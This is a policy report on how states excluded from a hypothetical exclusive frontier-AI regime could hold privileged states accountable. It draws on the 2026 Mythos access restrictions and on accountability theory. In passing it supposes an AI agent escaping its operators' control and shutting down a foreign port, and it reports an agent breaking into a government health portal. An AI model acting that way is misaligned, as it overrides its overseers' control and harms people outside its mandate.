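# Accountability and transparency toward states excluded from an international AI regime

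## Who is left outside an exclusive AI regime

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. In 2026 these are general-purpose models, trained on very large datasets and used for many tasks, from writing software to planning military operations. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for the US Congress, describe them as the most advanced models of this type. A handful of companies, mostly American or Chinese, build them.

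An international regime is a set of rules and arrangements through which states manage a common problem. Many regimes admit any state that accepts the rules, but an exclusive regime reserves membership, or its main rights, for some states. An exclusive AI regime could allow two or three governments to build or host the most capable systems under agreed safeguards, while all other states promise not to or cannot buy the chips. Privileged states hold the reserved right, while excluded states lack it and live with the consequences. No such regime exists for frontier AI today. Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on technology supply chains, and the US–China dialogue on AI both fall well short of one.

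If an exclusive AI regime did come into being, the excluded states would want to hold the privileged ones accountable, which means holding them to agreed standards and imposing consequences when they fall short. In other fields, diplomats have tried to do this with devices such as reports, conferences, inspections, hearings and courts. The question throughout this report is which of these ever made a powerful state act differently.

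### The case for keeping most states out

The main argument for exclusivity is that catastrophe is less likely when fewer states can build dangerous systems. Suppose each state able to build one has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it, independently of the others. With three such states, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent. With thirty, it is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent. Nobody knows the real figure for each state, and it probably isn't fixed. A state without competitors might take more care because it is not racing anyone, or less because nobody else can detect its mistakes. The calculation also leaves out the danger that the few states with these systems will use their monopoly against the states they exclude.

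A second argument concerns verification, which is checking by inspection, measurement or observation whether a state keeps its commitments. A flat ban makes this simpler. If a state may not run a very large AI data centre at all, an inspector who finds one has found a breach, and need not work out what the machines were computing. Privileged states are harder to check because they are allowed to have these data centres, so inspectors must find out how they are used. An exclusive regime therefore helps mainly with policing the excluded states.

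Both arguments assume that exclusion works. A column in Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, argues that when the US government restricts a model, it has to believe that it can judge the danger quickly enough, that the companies will comply, and that nobody will leak or copy the technology. The columnist calls these "fairly stringent assumptions", and industry forecasts support him. In June 2026 the US company Anthropic expected many other developers to match its most restricted model within 6 to 12 months. On that estimate, exclusion gives the privileged states a temporary lead, and outsiders will reasonably ask what those states do with it.

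### Four positions outside

Excluded states are in at least four different positions, and much confusion comes from treating them as one group.

Some outsiders are parties to the treaty but have fewer rights. The model is the two-tier Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. A state that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state. Five qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In exchange, it keeps the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all parties, including the five, undertake to pursue negotiations in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty does not require the five to accept inspections. Still, a non-nuclear party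 can cite the treaty's text, take part in a conference every five years, and withdraw on three months' notice.

Other states never joined the regime but are still affected by its rules. A country that wants to buy a reactor or an advanced chip may find that the exporting states have already agreed what they will sell and to whom. Those states promised this country nothing, so it cannot accuse them of breaking a promise. It can complain, look for another seller, build its own, or ask to join.

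Some partners have partial access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests American companies' models before release under voluntary agreements. It learns far more about those systems than a lesser treaty party would likely learn through any formal procedure, but it has no right to that information.

The last kind of outsider is the rival that the club's rules target. During the Cold War, Western governments ran a joint embargo committee, CoCom, whose whole purpose was to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. A rival's best leverage is its own capability, which it can offer to restrain if the club does the same. China is in this position towards American AI, and it may yet restrict access to its own models. The same column cites reports that the Chinese commerce ministry has met technology companies to examine export bans on their best models.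 Countries that now rely on cheap Chinese models would then be outsiders to both the American and Chinese regimes.

A precedent set by one kind of excluded state can mislead another. Non-nuclear states can confront the five nuclear-weapon states at an NPT conference because the five signed a promise, but a country outside an export-control group has no such promise to cite. Quiet lobbying may work for an ally, since the privileged state wants to keep the friendship, but fail for a rival. Details of a model's weaknesses help a partner defend itself but could help a rival attack or catch up, so a reporting system that works among friends may be one that no privileged state would extend to an adversary.

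A state's position also changes from one field to the next. Britain and China are both privileged under the NPT, but in frontier AI Britain is a partner and China is a rival. India never joined the NPT, yet it was reportedly among the countries that gained access to a restricted American model in 2026.

### The Mythos restrictions of 2026

The dispute over that model is the closest parallel so far to exclusion from such a regime. It grew out of the decisions of one government and one company, with some similar requests to a second company, OpenAI. No international regime was involved and no state had signed anything, so the dispute includes all the positions except that of a treaty party with fewer rights.

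In early April 2026 Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. The company did not release the model publicly because it judged it too easy to misuse. Partners in the programme, Project Glasswing, used it to search their own code, and had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by the time Anthropic published *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Most of the first partners were American, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase.

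Banks in Mumbai and Frankfurt run much of the same software as banks in New York. The limited rollout of Anthropic's Mythos model worried banks, regulators and governments outside the United States, and Business Standard reported that many of them sought access to the model or a briefing on the flaws it had found. In India, Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman held a meeting in April on the risk to the country's banks and told their association to prepare a joint response, according to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*.

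On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic did not name the countries, but the Financial Times, citing unnamed people, listed India, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and eight European states, plus NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. That list may be incomplete, but it includes no country in Africa or Latin America. Anthropic's stated criterion was how much damage an attack on a partner's code could do, and it estimated that for most partners more than 100 million people would be at risk. This criterion favours the makers of widely used software over countries that only depend on it.

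Ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its more heavily safeguarded public counterpart. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gave the order's terms the same evening, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter.

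The reasons are less clear. Anthropic said the letter contained no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. It also said other public models could find the same minor flaws. This is one side's account, from a company with a product to defend.

The order also shut out people abroad whom the United States would normally want to help. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order covered cyber defenders in partner countries. On 13 June, a group of Australian researchers, technologists and citizens published the *Open Letter Opposing the Suspension of Australian and US Allies Access* (2026), urging their prime minister to act against the "unilateral" decision.

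The leaders of the G7, the group of seven wealthy democracies, met in Evian, France, the following week. Three unnamed diplomats described talks there about letting "trusted partners" use the advanced American models. Much of the discussion was with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on the sidelines of the opening dinner. One diplomat said the partners might be countries or companies, a distinction that would matter greatly to a government seeking to become one. Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models* also quoted the White House, which confirmed only "an open line of communication with our allies".

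The phrase "trusted partners" reappeared on 26 June in a Commerce Department letter, seen by Reuters, that allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to some of them. Whatever the diplomats had hoped for at Evian, the first beneficiaries were more than 100 institutions, all in the United States (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*).

On 30 June the department lifted the controls. Chatham House and Harris and Cho report that they ended for both models, while the Business Standard columnist writes that Mythos 5 was still restricted to chosen partners. Both accounts can be right if the legal order ended but the practical limits stayed. By then the government had also extended its reach beyond Anthropic. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said officials had asked OpenAI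 to restrict its GPT-5.6 to approved partners at first. CNBC, citing two unnamed people, later reported that both companies' partner lists needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to Britain's AISI for testing, the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this had never happened before with an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, soon acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but stressed that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anthropic's own announcement described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", as quoted in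 Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. ENISA did not get 5.1 either, though it began testing the older Mythos 5 that month after long negotiations.

Politico then reported on 24 September that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. It cited two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. It remains unproven that this request is why AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1.

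The policy lasted only weeks in public view. On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said on the record that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not list them all. The US has continued to prefer its own agencies since the quarrel. For example, the December release of Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's US government cloud, described in unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), was for vetted US public-sector teams.

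### What the outsiders asked for

Outsiders pressed hardest for access, and Anthropic and Washington met that demand more often than any other, though only in part and on terms that could change overnight. Access was also less useful than it seemed. When India's cyber-response agency, CERT-In, got Mythos, it kept its tests small because the model ran on outside servers and the agency did not want to feed it sensitive government data, an unnamed official told The Indian Express. The same newspaper relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations. If that is accurate, an outsider with access would be exposing its weak points to a system that another state uses for attack.

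Excluded states can also ask for warnings, which are easier to grant than access. A bank does not need to run Mythos to benefit from knowing which of its systems has a hole. A briefing given too early or too widely can show attackers where to look before anyone has a patch, but the need is large. Some participants in the Mythos pilot reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, by their own count, and Anthropic has not published how severe they were or how many now have a fix. A state also does not have to own or license a frontier model to be harmed by one. Australian officials disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*.

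The June letter gave few reasons even to the company that had to obey it, and Bloomberg reported that AISI received no explanation for the missing Mythos 5.1. The senior official who spoke to Politico came closest to a justification, saying that these were American companies and that the government wanted US systems secure before partners saw the models. That explains why Americans go first, but not how long an ally must wait or what would shorten the wait.

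Foreign governments also wanted a say in the rules, especially in who counts as trusted, but they got only conversations. Those may have mattered in June, but according to IT Pro, the export controls ended through a bargain in which Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government more early access, and no foreign government was party to it. The reversal in October is better evidence of outside influence. The Telegraph, which broke the news, wrote that Narayan had lobbied for it, and the minister himself credited recent talks between ministers and technology executives. Britain had the best-funded testing body of its kind and a close alliance to draw on, while most excluded states have neither.

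Nobody abroad had a regular way to object, whereas Anthropic could go to court. In a separate dispute with the Defense Department earlier in the year, the company sued over two official designations of it as a security risk. One court permanently blocked one of them, and an appeals court upheld the other, but in both cases judges heard the complaint and had the power to overturn the decision. The Australians wrote an open letter to their own government, and the Europeans raised the matter around a dinner. Even Narayan, who had just succeeded, would not promise that his success would last. He told Bloomberg, in an interview carried by NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

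## What accountability means between unequal states

When British testers regained access to the newest American models in October 2026, their minister credited recent talks. He could cite no rule that gave Britain this access, and the US government had not accepted that it owed Britain an explanation. Britain had useful influence, but accountability also requires obligations that the more powerful state accepts.

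*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) offers a definition that scholars still build on. Accountability exists when some actors have the right to hold others to a set of standards, to judge whether they have met them, and to impose sanctions if they have not. Sanctions can range from lost reputation to lawful trade retaliation. The definition also requires that people generally accept as legitimate the standards, one party's right to wield power, and the other party's right to hold it to account.

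An invented case shows what each part does. Five states sign a treaty under which only they may build frontier AI. They promise to report any serious accident to a joint secretariat within three days. One member, state A, runs an AI agent that escapes its operators' control and shuts down the main port of an excluded state. State A reports the accident three weeks late.

The three-day rule is the standard. Without it, the port's government could complain but couldn't show that A had breached anything. If nobody has the authority to judge, A will say that its engineers needed three weeks to understand what happened, and the dispute will end there. If nobody can punish A, it can admit the breach and carry on as before.

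If the legitimacy condition required A to agree that the port's government may judge it, A could escape accountability by refusing. Grant and Keohane don't seem to require such consent. They treat the activist campaign against Nike in the late 1990s over its contractors' sweatshops as a case of accountability, although the company had not necessarily broken any law. The activists relied on a standard that a wide public shared. An excluded state can therefore do without A's consent if enough other people accept the rule and the state's right to invoke it, though such acceptance is harder to establish than a signature.

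### Transparency, vetoes, threats and consent

Transparency supplies only information. Foreign governments could read the terms of the American order of June 2026 against Mythos 5, but that gave them no way to contest it. Grant and Keohane think information may be the easiest part of accountability to achieve. They see sanctions as the weak point, since only the powerful can carry them out.

Checks and balances work before a decision, by requiring the agreement of someone with different interests, while accountability comes afterwards. In the US Constitution, the president's veto is a check and impeachment is a form of accountability. If A needed outside consent before it trained a larger model, that would be a check, and a hearing after the port accident would be accountability. Accountability can also influence decisions in advance, because A may take more care if it expects a hearing.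 But when nobody can repair the damage, a veto is worth far more to an excluded state than any later judgement, and the privileged states will resist it more strongly.

Force and threats also restrain states. Politicians often describe a military attack as "holding someone accountable", but Grant and Keohane reject that usage. They also do not count ordinary bargaining as accountability. States that haggled over tariffs in the nineteenth century limited one another, but they had made no earlier promises that either side could invoke. If the excluded state threatens to stop selling A a mineral that A's chip factories need, it is bargaining. The same cut-off becomes a sanction if the treaty allows it as a penalty for late reporting.

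Consent is also different from accountability. Keohane (2003), in *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, recalls the sovereign imagined by Thomas Hobbes, who has his subjects' authority to act for them but owes them no account. Excluded states could all ratify the AI treaty, and so authorise the club's privileges, without gaining any say over how the five use them. A government that signs in the hope of gaining a say later should have that say written into the treaty.

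### Accountable to whom?

Grant and Keohane describe two models of accountability. The powerful answer to those who gave them their power in the delegation model, and to those affected by their actions in the participation model. Each model has a strict variant, which treats the powerful as instruments, and a looser one, which leaves them room for judgement.

Under strict delegation, the power-holder is an agent who should do what the principal wants, as an employee does for an employer. Under looser delegation, the power-holder is a trustee, free to use its judgement as long as it stays within its office and serves that office's purpose. Judges are trustees in this sense, and sometimes have to rule against the people who appointed them. Strict participation is direct democracy, where the people affected give instructions and the power-holder follows them. In the looser, populist variant,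 a leader acts freely, and the people affected grant further powers if they approve of the results.

Suppose the club's secretariat kept the port accident secret because all five members told it to. It would have done its job perfectly as an agent of the five but failed as a trustee of a treaty whose preamble promises safety to every country. Under direct democracy, the excluded states would have instructed the secretariat themselves, perhaps to warn every port that runs the same software. Under the populist variant, they would have let it choose its methods and judged it by whether their ports stayed open. The trustee variant probably offers outsiders the most, since five powerful states might agree to a broad statement of purpose long before they agreed to take instructions from them.

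Participation by those affected has its own problem, because nearly everyone is affected by something. Grant and Keohane point out that, on a simple reading, anyone who buys petrol could claim a part in the deliberations of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. Global administrative law, a set of principles for international bodies on matters such as participation and giving reasons for decisions, offers one way to narrow the claim.

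The difference between the models explains how a club can be fully accountable to its members and still owe outsiders nothing. *Accountability in World Politics* (Keohane, 2006) calls accountability to members internal and accountability to outsiders external. The World Bank, which lends to developing countries, answers to the governments that fund it. According to Grant and Keohane, senior officials who severely antagonised the US government, such as former chief economist Joseph Stiglitz, had to resign. The Bank was strongly accountable to its funders in these cases, but not to the poor farmers whom its decisions affect.

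An AI club could work the same way. Its members could inspect one another every month, audit the secretariat and dismiss its director while the excluded states learned nothing. Better internal control might even leave outsiders worse off. *The scope of accountability of international organisations* (Andonova 2025) proposes that when powerful members secure strong accountability to themselves, weaker parties may lose access, particularly if their interests differ. It also proposes that powerful members can use the same leverage to make an organisation more open, as some did when the World Bank created its Inspection Panel. Both are propositions for further research, with examples supporting each.

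A regime's membership also matters. Grant and Keohane warn that cooperation inside informal networks of officials can easily become collusion against outsiders, and that only diversity among the participants is likely to prevent it. A club that included both the United States and China might therefore serve outsiders better than a club of close allies, because each rival would gain from exposing the other's accidents.

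### Seven mechanisms and one damaged port

Grant and Keohane identify seven accountability mechanisms that already operate in world politics. Keohane's 2003 list had eight, but their later list leaves out elections because there is no world electorate.

| Mechanism | Who holds to account | Who must answer | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Leaders of an organisation | A subordinate official | Lost career opportunities |
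| Supervisory | States | An international organisation and its head | Less freedom to act, loss of office |
| Fiscal | Funders | The body they fund | A smaller budget |
| Legal | Courts | An official or agency | From narrower authority to criminal penalties |
| Market | Investors and consumers | A firm or government | Dearer capital, or none |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Organisations and their leaders | Weaker ties and less support |
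| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | An individual or agency | Lost prestige and self-esteem |

The port's government could try each of these after the accident. The first four rely heavily on delegation, and the government has delegated nothing. Under hierarchical accountability, the secretariat's director can discipline an official who suppressed the report, but the director decides whether to do so and has no such authority over A.

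The five exercise supervisory accountability because they control the secretariat through its board. Grant and Keohane find that states themselves are subject to it mainly when they are poor and dependent and have accepted supervision in return for support, for instance from the International Monetary Fund. An AI club would probably inspect the excluded states more closely than its own members.

Fiscal accountability works for those who pay, and the port's government gives the club no money that it could withhold. Excluded states could change this by jointly funding the club's accident investigators and making next year's payment depend on prompt reports. The sum would have to be large enough that five rich states couldn't easily replace it.

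A court would suit the port's government better, because courts can hear parties who never delegated any power. But the court would need jurisdiction over A, and Grant and Keohane argue that no strong international legal structure governs the most powerful states. Their main exception is the World Trade Organization (WTO), which issues binding rulings on its members. Suing the secretariat instead would probably fail, because international organisations usually enjoy immunity. Andonova therefore lists legal mechanisms as not directly applicable to them.

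The remaining three are open to parties that never delegated anything. The port's government could use the market by refusing to buy from the company that built the agent. A small country might hurt itself more than it hurts the company, especially if every other good supplier also belongs to a club member. Forty countries buying together would have more leverage, and a famous brand has more to lose than an obscure supplier. Even so, the pressure falls on the company, and reaches A's government only if the company passes it on.

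Peer pressure works on A only if A needs the other side's cooperation. The other four members are A's peers in frontier AI, and one of them might take up the complaint for its own reasons. An excluded state with a respected testing institute, which the port's government lacks, comes closer to being a peer because A's engineers may want its findings.

The government's remaining option is to publish the dates, show that A broke its own promise, and hope that A's public reputation suffers. Every excluded state can at least attempt this, because it needs nobody's permission. Grant and Keohane conclude that peer and reputational accountability are the only external forms that very powerful states face consistently.

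The club's size also makes its members harder to hold accountable. If all five approve a safeguard that later fails, each can blame the other four. Keohane noted in 2003 that insiders can often tell who in a group was responsible, while outsiders cannot. A treaty could reduce the problem by making one state responsible for each frontier system.

### The power to punish

Keohane's 2003 article, written with the UN Security Council in mind, treats accountability as a relation of power. A party that cannot punish others cannot hold them to account, whatever its formal title. Keohane writes that a member of the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet legislature, who demanded an account from Stalin "would have had a short life expectancy", even though Stalin was formally the legislature's agent.

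*Accountability in an unequal world* argues that weaker actors cannot hold stronger ones accountable, because accountability requires sanctions for unexcused failures and weaker actors cannot sanction stronger ones. It proposes "surrogate accountability", in which a third party stands in for the weaker actor, but describes this as usually inferior to the standard kind. The argument applies with special force to an exclusive AI regime, because the regime itself helps keep outsiders weak by barring them from building frontier AI, which also prevents them from using the threat of building more as a sanction.

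*Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* describes accountability as a relation between an actor and an audience, often called a forum, in which sanctions are possible but not essential. On that view, A is accountable to some degree if it has to explain itself to the port's government. This is a low standard, because A could meet it by sending a diplomat every year to explain why the last report was late, even if it kept filing late.

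Still, weak states may have one way to punish a powerful state, which is to damage its reputation. Keohane himself explained in 2006 how this could work on a powerful democracy. Criticism from abroad gives arguments and moral support to the government's opponents at home. Other citizens may not care about the criticism itself but worry that it hurts their country's standing. His example is the abuse of prisoners by the United States at Abu Ghraib and Guantánamo. He found the American public's reaction remarkably muted, and thought the stronger reaction elsewhere had kept the issue alive, even inside the United States.

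Some of the best evidence against the reputational claim comes from the same scholar. In *Commentary on the Democratic Accountability of Non-Governmental Organizations*, Keohane (2002) observed that the United States had refused to pay its UN dues for over a decade, ignored General Assembly resolutions, and dismissed its allies' reservations when it chose. Its reputation suffered somewhat, but he doubted that this made it much less effective. A year later, France, Germany and Russia tried to deny legitimacy to the American attack on Iraq, but it went ahead. If those three couldn't restrain the United States by damaging its reputation, the port's government should not expect to do so alone.

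Grant and Keohane attribute that failure partly to the lack of a firm consensus on what counted as legitimate. They add that a powerful state may be largely immune to foreign criticism unless its own public turns against the leaders being criticised. The reputational claim therefore holds in a narrower form, in which an excluded state can start the process but usually needs someone with more power over A, such as its voters, legislators or allies, to finish it. A precise rule helps because it is easier to shame a government for reporting on day 24 instead of day 3 than for general irresponsibility.

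Accountability through domestic opinion is also weaker where a government tolerates little open opposition, which matters if China is a member of the club. Keohane does cite China's efforts to change its practices and gain acceptance in the world economy as a sign that reputation influences states. But acceptance also brought trade, so it is hard to know how much reputation mattered.

### The constraint test

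A mechanism can meet the definition of accountability without restraining anyone. Keohane requires that the account-holder be able to impose a penalty, but he does not assume that the penalty will change anyone's behaviour. A threat may also restrain a state without being a form of accountability. Whether a state was restrained in practice therefore needs a separate test.

The constraint test grades what the powerful state did when outsiders used a mechanism. There are four grades: the state ignored them, gave them an answer, changed a procedure, or changed its conduct. After the port accident, for example, A could stay silent, publish an account of what went wrong, accept a new rule requiring it to notify affected countries directly, or keep its agents away from outside networks until it knew how to contain them.

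The middle grades are easy to overrate. Andonova warns that reputational pressure on international organisations may produce mostly public relations, and that a growing number of internal procedures can shield them from outside scrutiny. If A adopts the notification rule and then reports the next accident late, it has changed a procedure but not its conduct. The test also misses cases where the mechanism works by deterrence, because an abuse prevented by fear of a sanction leaves no incident to grade. An absence of recorded incidents could equally mean that nobody bothered to use the mechanism.

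It is harder to establish why a state acted than what it did. A state that changes course after a complaint may have done so because of the complaint, because an ally pressed it, or because the change suited it anyway. Scholars of international norms have long struggled with this problem, and few had demonstrated the effect of norms on domestic politics when Risse, Ropp and Sikkink set out to trace it through case studies in *The Power of Human Rights*.

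Farm subsidies show how hard it can be to separate the causes of a policy change. During the WTO's Doha Round trade talks, poor countries attacked the subsidies that rich countries paid their farmers, which were about seven times as large as all official development aid. Rich governments had trouble defending them, partly because they had spent years criticising one another's protectionism. By 2005 the WTO was moving haltingly towards limits, but poor countries were also refusing to make trade agreements without concessions on subsidies. Grant and Keohane think both reputational pressure and bargaining contributed to the result. They also report a growing consensus that the subsidies were inefficient, which gave rich governments their own reason to cut them.

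A few comparisons can help explain why A changed its behavior. If A had planned its new safeguards before the accident, the complaint probably didn't cause them. If A gave way only on points that its allies also raised, the allies may deserve most of the credit. The outsiders' complaint is more likely to have had an effect when A accepts a burden that it had refused before they complained, and when similar states that faced no complaint don't change their behavior.

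Britain's experience in October 2026 receives the top grade for conduct because its testers got the models. The minister's lobbying may have been the decisive cause, but Washington and the companies could also have wanted the test results.

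## Arguments that outsiders are owed an account, and objections

Britain had no promise to cite when it sought the newest American models, and neither did the port's government, because state A had promised prompt reports only to its fellow club members. If outsiders have a right to an explanation in such cases, the right must rest on something other than an agreement. The usual candidate is the power that the regime holds over them:

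1. The regime exercises power over the states it excludes.
2. Those states did not freely consent to this power and cannot escape it.
3. Anyone who holds such power over others must justify it to them.
4. People can judge a justification only if they have information, reasons and some way to have the decision reviewed.

If all four premises hold, the regime owes excluded states information, reasons and review.

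### From power to a duty to explain

The club could object that it does not govern outsiders by keeping its models to itself, just as a car maker does not govern other car makers by keeping its best engine to itself. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane 2006) defines ruling as issuing rules and trying to secure compliance by penalizing disobedience or rewarding obedience. The club does this if it cuts off chips to any country that builds a very large data centre, whether or not that country signed an agreement. Merely declining to share models does not meet the definition, so the argument from power applies only to a regime that polices outsiders.

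It also doesn't cover the port accident, because A damaged the port without trying to govern it. The port's government has a simpler claim to an explanation, because anyone who injures a stranger owes them one, however little power the injurer holds.

Some excluded states will have signed the treaty, and the club can point out that they agreed to the club's privileges. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that such agreement justifies much. They argue that a weak democracy hardly joins the WTO voluntarily, because staying out would hurt it so much. But a bad alternative doesn't by itself invalidate consent, since a patient who agrees to surgery to avoid death has still agreed. Consent seems much weaker when the party asking for it made the alternative bad, as an AI club would if it denied chips to every country that refused to sign. Even free consent justifies less as officials make decisions that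 no signatory had in mind. And a country that left the treaty would still be exposed to the club's power, because its hospitals would still run software that the members' models can break into.

A government may accept all this and still say that it answers only to its own citizens. Democracies work that way by design, though Buchanan and Keohane call this a deep flaw from the standpoint of any morality that counts everyone's interests. A maxim of Roman law also weighs against the government's position. As Stewart (2014) recounts in *Addressing Problems of Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance*, it held that all those affected should be heard and agree, and it applied, for example, when several guardians shared one ward. In medieval England people applied the maxim to the government of church and realm. Members of the community kept the right to notice and a hearing, but their actual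 consent was no longer required. Excluded states can plausibly claim that weaker right. But the maxim applied within a community, so it will not persuade a government that denies belonging to any community with the people of the port. Such a government might still explain itself out of prudence, because the club needs outsiders to obey its rules, but that would not give it a duty to do so.

One objection to the last premise is that a policy can be right, and can prevent catastrophes, even if nobody outside the club knows the reasons for it. But without those reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the club is careful or just lucky. Buchanan and Keohane compare them to a used-car buyer who can fairly infer that something is wrong when the seller won't let a mechanic inspect the car. A car seller has no honest reason to refuse, however, while an AI club does, because technical details could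 help others build or attack. Silence counts most heavily against the club when it withholds harmless facts, such as the date of an accident. The premise also supports a claim to review less directly than it supports a claim to information and reasons. An outsider can assess a published reason without a tribunal, and needs one only if it finds the reason bad and wants the decision changed.

### Global administrative law

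Lawyers have tried to turn this moral claim into working rules. In *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law*, Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005) observe that international bodies now do much of what government agencies do at home, but largely without the procedures and courts that restrain those agencies. They call the mechanisms, principles and practices that make such bodies accountable "global administrative law". These work in particular through transparency, participation, reasoned decisions, legality and review.

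By administration they mean making rules, ruling on cases and taking other decisions, short of negotiating a treaty or settling a dispute between states. The negotiation of an AI treaty would fall outside this. The club's later decisions about which chips are too powerful to export, or which hospitals count as trusted, would fall inside. Five types of body can take such decisions:

| Type of body | Example from 2005 | Possible AI counterpart |
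|---|---|---|
| Formal intergovernmental organisation | UN Security Council and its committees | The club's secretariat and board |
| Informal network of national officials | Basel Committee of central bankers | A standing group of national AI testing institutes |
| National regulator acting on matters of international concern | Environmental agencies that carry out treaties | An export office that applies the club's chip rules |
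| Mixed public and private body | Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets food standards | A board of governments and companies that sets safety tests |
| Private body with regulatory functions | International Organization for Standardization | An industry association that certifies data centres |

The US Commerce Department's order of June 2026 against Anthropic's models was not part of an international regime. It may still fall within the field, because Kingsbury and colleagues include national agencies that regulate activity abroad. Anthropic's own choice of partners is a harder case, because Kingsbury and colleagues extend the field to private bodies only cautiously, and a company choosing its customers is not obviously a regulator.

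The five principles cover a decision from start to finish. Participation gives those affected a chance to make their case beforehand, and transparency lets them see the relevant documents. A reasoned decision responds to their main arguments. Legality keeps the body within its powers and its own rules, and review lets someone independent check the result.

Some bodies had already adopted parts of this by 2005. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, let even non-member governments comment before it listed them as uncooperative. In a 1998 case about US restrictions on shrimp imports, the WTO's Appellate Body faulted the United States for giving exporting countries no formal chance to be heard or to answer arguments against them. Both examples support excluded states' case for a hearing, because the governments that gained one had no vote in the body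 that acted against them. The Basel Committee went further in giving reasons when it revised its rules on bank capital. It posted drafts, invited comments and explained its changes.

Most bodies did much less. Few gave reasons for their general rules, and the Security Council, which had not yet appointed its sanctions ombudsperson, had no independent review of its sanctions decisions. Calling the principles "law" also overstates their status. Kingsbury and colleagues call the field embryonic and note that treaties rarely lay down such procedures and that those that do usually bind states, not international bodies. An excluded state can cite the principles as good practice, but it can seldom enforce them in court.

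Kingsbury and colleagues also discuss three purposes for this law, in which excluded states have very different stakes. The first is internal accountability, which keeps the parts of a regime obedient to its centre. The World Bank's board, for example, gained a check on the Bank's managers by creating a panel to hear complaints about projects. Such control need not help outsiders on its own. The second purpose is to protect rights, mainly those of individuals and firms but also those of states. The third and most ambitious is to promote democracy, but the three lawyers find no convincing theory of democracy for the whole world. They suggest setting the question aside for now and concentrating on abuses of power.

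The rights of states are probably the best basis for an excluded government's claim to an account. Kingsbury and colleagues think this basis suits a world whose governments share few values, and they describe arms control as a field where states traditionally cooperate only as far as they agree. But it supports a narrower claim, because it entitles a government to a hearing before the regime blacklists it, but not to a share in deciding the regime's purpose.

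### Stewart's problem of disregard

Stewart, one of the three, later argued that global regulators systematically give more weight to powerful states and well-organised businesses than to weakly organised groups and vulnerable individuals, which he calls disregard. A body can disregard people by never gathering information about how it will affect them, giving them no chance to speak, or harming them without justification. In Haiti, for instance, UN peacekeepers introduced cholera through poor sanitation, some eight thousand people died, and the UN denied compensation. Stewart also sees disregard in the overall pattern of regulation, because the regimes that promote trade and investment are strong while those that protect social and environmental interests are weak.

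Not everyone affected by a decision can claim to have their interests considered, because specialised bodies would then never finish their work. Who can depends largely on the body's mission and how serious the harm is. A technical standard may barely affect anyone outside the group that sets it, while a patent rule can determine who gets a life-saving medicine.

Stewart deliberately leaves aside the disregard of weaker states, which he thinks raises significantly different issues, so applying his idea to states takes some care. Unlike the cholera victims, a state has diplomats and a seat at the UN. Its government may itself disregard the dockworkers who lose their wages when a port closes. The idea fits better when an excluded government speaks for people the club has harmed than when it defends its own prestige.

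He defines accountability narrowly. Like Grant and Keohane, he ties it to sanctions, but he also requires an identifiable party with the authority to demand an account and obtain a remedy. Elections, hierarchy, supervision, control of funds and law qualify. He excludes markets and reputation, two of Grant and Keohane's seven mechanisms, because nobody has a right to invoke them. He excludes transparency, reason-giving and "non-decisional participation" (a chance to be heard without a vote) for the same reason.

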